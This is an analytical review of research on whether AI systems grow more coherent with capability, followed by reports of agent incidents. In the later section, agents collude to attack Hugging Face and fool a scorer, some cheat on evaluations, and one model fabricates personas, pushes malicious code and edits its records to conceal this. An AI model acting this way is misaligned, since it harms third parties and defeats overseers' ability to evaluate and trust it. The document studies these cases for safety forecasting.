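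The title of their commentary raises the question of consciousness, which finding a workspace can't settle by itself. People who accept the theory have a reason to take the possibility seriously, while those who think consciousness requires a body or living tissue do not. According to Hugging Face's explanation, the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

We also learn little about what a system wants by finding that it has a workspace. Of two people with the same kind of workspace, one might use it to plan a charity dinner and the other to plan a burglary. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, forecasters have some reason to expect advanced AI to separate deliberate thought from automatic processing, as people do, but no new reason to expect it to share human drives.

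## Experiments on whether coherence grows with capability

A forecaster who uses the ideal rational agent as a template expects AI systems to become more coherent as they become more capable. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by asking weaker and stronger language models the same questions. The results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers use "coherence" for two different properties.

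*Preference coherence* is how far a system's choices fit the axioms of expected utility theory. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a system's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A travel assistant might have circular preferences among three hotels but give the same answers every time. Another might rank the hotels consistently but make a different mistake each time it adds up the bill. A model could therefore improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

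### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of preference coherence. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving 5,000 dollars, or physicists discovering a new fundamental particle. They then showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used about 9,000, concentrating on the most informative ones. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

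Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers gave each event an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50 percent, a gap of 1 into 84 percent and a gap of 2 into 98 percent. For example, say the particle has an average utility of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6, while the mug has an average of −0.1 and a spread of 0.8. The gap between the averages is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the particle 84 percent of the time.

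Mazeika and colleagues tested these utilities by using them to predict choices between pairs they had left out of the fitting. They report that the predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answers at random. This accuracy partly answers Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function, because the function for his twitching robot couldn't predict anything new.

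The predictions were also better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with a correlation of 0.76. Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models. A model that compared three events in pairs and answered at random would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models the figure was below 1 percent. The researchers also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. More capable models gave a lottery a utility closer to its expected utility.

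In another of their results, models became more like people in how they handled time as they grew, even though they became more like the ideal agent in how they handled risk. An ideal agent that values the future less than the present should usually discount it *exponentially*, losing the same proportion of value for each extra day. People tend to discount *hyperbolically*, steeply at first and then more gently. A person who discounts this way may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but switch to the 100 dollars once it is available immediately. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better than the exponential one.

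Larger models also had increasingly similar utilities, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, some of the extra consistency may come from learning a widely shared human ranking more accurately, rather than from the pressures towards rationality that Omohundro and Grace describe.

### Answers that depend on the order

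A model that always answers "A" will choose each event in half of its 20 answers, which the method counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order so that a preference for the first option wouldn't distort the utilities, and they found that larger models' answers changed less between the two orders. But the swapping also hides a kind of inconsistency that would matter in use. A customer who asks an assistant to choose between two insurance policies sees only one answer, which may depend on which policy was listed first.

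Asking a model to explain its reasoning before choosing doesn't necessarily make its choices more coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly four small open models favoured an option because of its position. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen 3 8B switched to favouring the other position, and more strongly than before. The reasoning also generally made choices more predictable, so a model can become more decisive without its choices depending more on what the options are. These results may not carry over to larger models that developers have trained extensively to reason.

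### More of a good thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step "value ladder". A ladder about an endangered frog might start with a few frozen cells in a laboratory and end with a healthy population in the wild. People reviewed the ladders, a second model checked them, and the researchers kept 100.

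They then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, one for each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated statement. Each curve shows how often the model chose the ladder's statement as that statement improved. A curve passes if it never goes down. For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent pass, but a fall from 50 to 48 percent at the fifth step would make the curve fail.

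Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of curves passed. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97 percent of the time, so disagreement about which version was better can't explain the failures. Models preferred the healthy wild population to the frozen cells, but when each was compared with something unrelated, they were sometimes less likely to choose the wild population.

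The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| **Nemotron 3 Super** | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| **GLM-4.5 Hybrid** | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal and two other models only slightly, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Size had no consistent effect. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones, as companies do, may give the small models more consistent preferences.

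These findings conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Three events picked at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, so a model would have to be very inconsistent to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so they are easier to reverse. A curve also fails if any one of its six steps goes the wrong way. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of doing so, about 61 percent of curves would pass, which is close to the actual average. The same model could therefore have a fairly reliable overall ranking and still make many small reversals. For most ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

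A high pass rate isn't always a sign of well-ordered preferences either, because a completely flat curve never goes down and so passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate in the study, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58 percent of them showed a statistically reliable upward trend with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed such a trend in 86 percent of its curves but had one of the lowest pass rates. Flat curves made Opus's pass rate easier to achieve, though they may be quite sensible. Someone may care so much more about a cure for malaria than about frogs that no improvement for the frogs would change their choice.

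The study also includes a version of GLM-4.5 that had been through pretraining but not post-training. Only 10.1 percent of its curves passed, against 79.5 percent for the finished model with reasoning off. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from post-training, because the researchers scored the pretrained version from its probabilities instead of counting its answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail. By a measure that tolerates small dips, its curves fitted a rising pattern about as well as the finished model's did.

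Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about saving lives and species. Reasoning widened the difference. It raised the full GPT-5.4 from 56 to 90 percent on lives and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. This fits Goldstein's argument that a model trained on many people's opinions can end up with circular preferences, as a committee can. It also suggests that more reasoning will improve consistency least on questions where people disagree.

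In a later paper, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) cite both studies in support of a more optimistic claim, that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training. The claim about training has other support, since developers now train some models to behave the same way when a prompt changes only in an irrelevant detail. The GPT-5.4 results don't fit the claim about scale well.

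### How much of a model's error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what the failures of very capable systems will look like. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. To find out which is more likely, they gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

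error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and the error separately, then divide the total variance by the total error. A score of 0 means that the model makes exactly the same mistake every time. A score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all of its error is scatter.

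The experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. They also used SWE-bench, in which a model must fix bugs in real software, and questions about AI risk, including how a model feels about being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes.

The clearest result was that, across all these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although the trend was noisy.

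### Why a better model can score as less coherent

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of error, but they got similar patterns with squared error, which is easier to calculate by hand. Say the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers either A or B. We can write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). If the model answers A with probability p, its average answer is (p, 1 − p), and so:

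bias² = (1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error = 2(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. On this question, the model's error-incoherence is just its success rate.

| How often the model is right | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Half the time** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **90 percent of the time** | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

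The third model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the first, yet it has the highest error-incoherence, even though its mistakes are no more varied. Whenever it goes wrong, it answers B. If it scattered its wrong answers evenly over three options, its score would rise only from 0.90 to about 0.93. So when a model is usually right, its score is very weak evidence about whether its mistakes have anything in common. For instance, an agent that does its job nine times out of ten, and on the tenth always copies the customer's passwords to the same address, would score 0.9.

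Over many questions, error-incoherence can distinguish between models with the same success rate. A model with a 90 percent chance of getting each of ten questions right scores 0.9, while one that always gets nine right and always gets the tenth wrong scores 0. The larger Qwen3 models could therefore improve on easy questions and have lower error-incoherence at the same time, because their remaining mistakes were more often on questions they got wrong every time.

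The result about length holds up fairly well despite this problem. Models reasoned longest on the hardest questions, which they got right less often, and in the example a lower success rate reduces the score. Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate but had substantially higher error-incoherence, so a difference in accuracy can't be the main explanation.

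It is less clear that longer reasoning causes the scatter. A model that is unsure may both reason for longer and settle on different answers. On some questions, a long argument may also be able to make several answers plausible, when a short one could do so for only one. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning were enough to make a model erratic, we would expect error-incoherence to rise.

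The result about size is weaker. Forecasters can't infer from it that larger models fail in more chaotic ways, because the larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, and improvement alone can raise the ratio, as in the worked example. Hägele and colleagues are right that size didn't remove the variation on hard questions, and that bias there shrank faster than variance.

Variance is also much easier to reduce than bias. If a model's error on a question is half bias and half variance, averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, so its share of the error falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The researchers confirmed with o4-mini that averaging has this effect. They add that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, which may be unable to undo an action such as a bank transfer and try again.

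### A toy optimiser and a survey

Two of the paper's other results seem to show more clearly that coherence falls as capability rises. In one, the researchers wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. They trained small networks of various sizes to imitate its steps, then let each network take its own steps, each starting where the last one ended. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

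If this were true of advanced AI, it would be good news for anyone worried that AI will skilfully pursue the wrong goal. But the networks had only one objective to learn, and their training data always demonstrated it correctly. The smaller networks failed to reach the bottom because they couldn't follow the route, and there is no reason to think they had learned a different goal.

The other result comes from a survey that one of the paper's authors published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

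*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on that earlier work, points out that the respondents were the author's friends and finds his arguments too weak to support his conclusions. It is also somewhat unclear what the respondents were judging, because the survey explained coherence partly as behaviour that fits a single fixed goal and partly as not being a self-undermining mess. A thermostat fits a single goal better than any company does, because it does so little. A person with twenty projects may look incoherent by the first standard even if the projects don't interfere with each other.

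An incoherent agent can also be powerful, like the successful companies with inconsistent boards that Bales described. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect incoherence to make an intelligent system harmless.

### The dispute over the conclusions

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that the paper defines incoherence in a technical sense but draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, but the error is so small that the model could be extremely good at pursuing a goal its makers dislike. RobertM also says that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups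 of questions.

Another reader pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move at random a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If a researcher marked only one move as correct in each round, half of this player's squared error would come from variance, even though it would be playing as an ideal rational agent should.

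One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", and the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of length their most robust finding.

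Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the co-author who ran the survey, defended the rest of the paper. He thinks RobertM confuses how often a system fails with what its failures are like. AI companies are working hard to make failures rarer, but they aren't trying to change the proportion that comes from variance. He also thinks RobertM's imaginary model would be much better to have, because if it ever pursued an unintended goal, it probably wouldn't pursue the same one in every copy or keep it up for long.

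He is right that the two questions are different, but his reassurance depends on the rare mistakes being varied, and the ratio can't establish that for a model that is usually right. He also replies to RobertM's complaint that the paper ignores systems that deceive their developers. He says such a system would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would show up as bias. But that would happen only if the researchers' tests caught the failures. A system that behaved perfectly during testing would have no measured error to divide into bias and variance.

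Sohl-Dickstein counts two settings out of three, the survey and the toy optimiser, in which more intelligent systems had more incoherent errors. The results are mixed in the third, the only one to measure language models on ordinary questions. This setting should count most in a forecast about language models, so RobertM has the stronger argument on the effect of size.

A reader who defended the paper gave a better reason to take its question seriously. People who fear misaligned AI often expect a system to become good at achieving goals in general before it acquires the right goal. Such a system would be skilled at pursuing the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent rather than random. If very capable systems failed in scattered ways, this would count against that expectation. The experiments so far are too limited to settle the matter, but they show a way to investigate it.

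Hägele and colleagues assume that the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted, because the tasks had clear right answers. They also allow that models could fail seriously and consistently if developers reward the wrong thing, since a more capable model should learn to do the wrong thing more reliably. They conclude that such mistakes, including reward hacking, deserve relatively more attention.

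### Newer models and their beliefs

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models that were current in October 2026. The study concerns beliefs instead of preferences, and asks whether a model's probabilities obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(z₁)P(X | z₁) + P(z₂)P(X | z₂) + …

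A model might read a news source's record and estimate a 60 percent chance that the source is careful. It might also estimate that a report has a 90 percent chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50 percent chance if it is careless. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model gives 80 percent when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent, and a bookmaker could profit from the difference.

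Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. He measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the example the gap is 0.34. He also repeated some questions in three different wordings to separate gaps that persisted from those that depended on the wording.

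| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| **Grok 4.7** | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| **GLM 5.3** | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

Potash calculated the persistent gap from fewer questions and gave more weight to large gaps, so it can be larger than the average gap. The averages are based on only 90 items, so many of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. But the top two models were clearly more coherent than the bottom three. Opus 5.5 also did much better than Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model from the same company, which is consistent with the rational-agent forecast.

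Separating the two kinds of gap reveals a difference between GLM and Gemini, which have the same average gap. GLM's gap mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should remove much of it. Gemini's tended to remain however Potash phrased the question, so asking it ten times would produce a more stable answer that was still inconsistent with its other beliefs.

Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The two best models used the fewest tokens, and when a model happened to reason longer about one wording of a question than another, its gap was no smaller or larger on average. This differs from what Ajayi and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on, and from the rise in error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found in longer attempts. The three studies measured different things, so all three results could be correct. Anyone forecasting whether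 longer thinking will make future systems more coherent therefore has to specify which kind of coherence they mean.

All seven models were nearly perfect when the question gave every number and only required a calculation. They had more trouble with claims made up of several linked parts, based on reports from sources of varying reliability. On the versions that described the evidence only in words, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Both models did well on a simpler task, using a verbal description to work out which of three faults a machine had, so vague wording alone wasn't the problem. The pattern fits the idea that training makes models consistent first on tasks with checkable answers, though calculations may just be easier.

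For every model, larger gaps correlated with less accurate answers. Developers can measure a gap without knowing the correct answer, so they could use it to find unreliable answers or penalise it during training. The AI safety organisation LawZero plans to train a system with a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. If this works, the system will have coherent beliefs without being given any goal of its own.

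## What AI agents have done in tests and in use

A model that gives consistent answers about probabilities may still act in surprising ways when it has a task to finish. Developers now let agents work alone for hours or days, and some agents have broken rules. Such an agent may be choosing whatever means serve its goal, as the rational-agent abstraction assumes. It may instead resemble a human worker who cuts corners under pressure or goes along with colleagues, or training may have given it a habit of pursuing high scores.

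These explanations overlap, since training on reward could also produce a planner, but they lead to different predictions. A planner should drop a method once it stops being useful. A human-like worker should care what colleagues are doing and who might get hurt. A habit should appear wherever a task resembles the training tasks, even if it achieves nothing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other route. The test's makers did not intend any of the tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into this way.

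OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at the company investigating what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board that one of them had set up, and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

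Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

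The investigators had AI agents sort the motives of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in getting login details or shared infrastructure. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

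| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | Agents weighed risks, divided up the work and sought access that would help with many tasks | Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them |
| **Human-like worker** | Agents made sacrifices for the group and used their peers' conduct as an excuse | Copies of one model may act alike without influencing each other |
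| **Trained habit** | Agents had used similar message boards during training, and they concentrated on an automated scorer | They invented new methods and changed them when experiments failed |

Some of the agents' reasoning looks very much like planning. One agent considered running an experiment on the scorer, estimated the possible benefit at less than 5 percent and the risk of failing its own task at perhaps more than 20 percent, and dropped the idea. The agents' interest in login details also roughly fits what instrumental convergence predicts. But they rarely planned for anything beyond the test. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people. A planner with goals beyond the test would have had good reason to worry about people stopping it.

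Other agents took risks that could not help them. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so any agent that tested the scorer would give others information it could never use itself. Coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer still had a very large budget but believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A loyal colleague would have a reason to run the experiment, as would a planner that wanted every copy to succeed. A planner that cared only about its own score might see no harm in the experiment but would have nothing to gain from it.

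An OpenAI researcher offered another possible explanation, that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May, two months before the attack. If cooperating had helped the agents earn rewards, they might have kept doing it when it no longer helped them.

### Following the crowd, or making the same choice

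One agent justified taking part with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A person might make the same excuse, but language models are trained on many human excuses, so the wording is weak evidence that the agent reasons as people do.

Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some time, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. Nearly all 533 ran on the same network and read the same news at about the same time, so each might have made the same choice without any encouragement. The high rate is therefore weaker evidence of social pressure than it would be among human employees. Researchers could test whether encouragement mattered by offering some agents the same opportunity without telling them that others had taken it.

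The agents' ethical objections were also uneven. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another, which was probably taking part in the hacking itself, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). People are sometimes inconsistent in this way, but a model that had learned separate rules about emails and servers might be too. Among about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to.

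In the transcript samples that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of it. They knew what their instructions required and did something else, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's slogan about the genie that knows but doesn't care. An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought of their search as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts make this hard to believe of the agents in general.

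### How good is a model that cheats?

A month before the break-in, METR (2026) had tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

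Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 33 percent if we leave those attempts out, and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure would give it a time horizon of more than ten hours. METR had the same problem with its real results:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
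|---|---|---|
| **As failure, its usual rule** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. The lowest is about the same as the figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A planner or a tired employee might cheat on these tasks because honest work was unlikely to succeed. A habit of cheating could also be strongest on long tasks, if honest attempts at them had rarely earned a reward in training.

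### Does a reward hacker want the reward?

Reward hacking shows that a model is not simply trying to do what its developers wanted. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes fabricated research results. An agent that mainly wanted to learn the answer to a research question would have no reason to invent data.

If Turner and Pope are right about how reward shapes values, the model doesn't necessarily want a high score. Some of the agents at Hugging Face also gave up what chance they had of scoring well so that others could learn about the scorer, which suggests that the agents there weren't simply trying to maximise their own scores.

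METR thinks that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If a model had a fixed desire for high scores, a polite request to solve the problem honestly should make little difference unless it changed the odds of success. A sharp drop in cheating after such a request would suggest that the cheating was a habit that depends on context, or that the model had misjudged what the user would tolerate, as a worker might misjudge a boss.

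Sol's cheating was also fairly easy to see, although METR normally counts detected cheating as failure. A careful planner that knew this and wanted to pass would have hidden it better. But OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such conduct was visible, because this suggests developers would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, since it might only have learned to avoid detection.

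Models other than Sol also cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every frontier model it tested for it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. This fits the warning in *The Hot Mess of AI* that models may fail consistently when developers reward the wrong thing. A shared habit would be unsurprising, because companies train their models on much of the same human writing, which includes plenty of advice on how to cheat, and use similar methods to train them on tasks with checkable answers.

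### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI had an incident of its own in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. It asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs they also used the internet to target real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) give these figures:

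| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

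AISI attributes this mainly to persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, including deception. This is close to the planner explanation, and the agent's response to the challenge supports it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a task that seemed impossible within those limits can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, an instruction most human workers would not need.

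In October 2026 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which tests the explanations more directly by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

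The UK's AI safety institute (AISI) also edited Mythos 5's summary of its own work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the model made a faulty argument about whether a target was real, it always concluded that the target was not. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company.

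People who badly want something are good at finding reasons why it will do no harm, which is an example of motivated reasoning. A planner indifferent to other people wouldn't need such an excuse. But the excuse could also come from training. People in training exercises usually are simulated, so the model may often have been rewarded after concluding "this is only a test". A useful further experiment would be to tell the model that the attack could not help it get the data. A planner should then stop, while a model acting from habit might carry on.

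The situation alone does not explain the attack either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run many times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The comparison slightly favours the other models because they had to continue a plan that Mythos 5 had started. Even so, a forecaster who knew only that the agent was a capable language model with a difficult task could not have predicted the result.

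Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested. If they behaved well because they recognised a test, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

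### What incident reports leave out

People hear about these cases because something went wrong. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents took no unsanctioned action. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched. The others may have behaved well, cheated on their own or never found the board.

The conditions were also unusual. The tasks required hacking, and some were impossible. AISI had switched off the companies' filters against dangerous requests, and OpenAI says its models also had reduced safeguards. An agent that books flights or keeps accounts will rarely face such conditions, so the rates in these tests are a poor guide to ordinary use. They may be more useful for predicting what a very persistent system does when it can't succeed honestly.

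Outsiders also depend on the companies for evidence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation, although the investigators say the final report notes any important omissions. It also had the right to review METR's account of Sol before publication. The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with AISI's case, in which a government body disclosed failures in its own test.

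The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about actions. OpenAI's investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to summarize them. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which could make its summaries too charitable. The transcripts may also mislead, since Mythos 5's stated reasons often didn't match what it did. We can have more confidence in the finding about the scorer because it doesn't rest only on what agents wrote about their motives. Before the attack, most activity on the message board went into projects to fool the scorer.

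To find out whether a habit came from training, researchers would need to study the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged the misbehaviour. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover this. AISI could run Mythos 5 again and change one detail at a time, but the investigators at OpenAI could not do the same with the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and closed to research.

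## How forecasters changed their weights, and whether they should have

In January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jacob Steinhardt listed the templates he used for thinking about future AI systems and gave each one a weight:

| Template | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| **Current machine learning** | 4 | 37% |
| **Complex systems** | 3 | 28% |
| **Thought experiments** | 2 | 19% |
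| **Evolution** | 0.5 | 5% |
| **The economy** | 0.4 | 4% |
| **Humans** | 0.3 | 3% |
| **Corporations** | 0.2 | 2% |
| **Biological systems** | 0.2 | 2% |
| **Non-human animals** | 0.1 | 1% |

Complex systems are systems with many interacting parts, such as ecosystems. Thought experiments include working out what an ideal rational agent would do.

Good forecasters usually average several comparisons instead of trusting one, and Steinhardt wanted to do the same. He gave broad classes much more weight than single examples. He counted humans as a single example, so they got only about 3 percent of the total. He thought many people weighted current systems over thought experiments, or the reverse, by 5 to 1 or more. He considered both extremes indefensible, but he would have accepted someone who reversed his own ratio of 2 to 1. People who look only at current systems often miss important developments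 that thought experiments sometimes catch.

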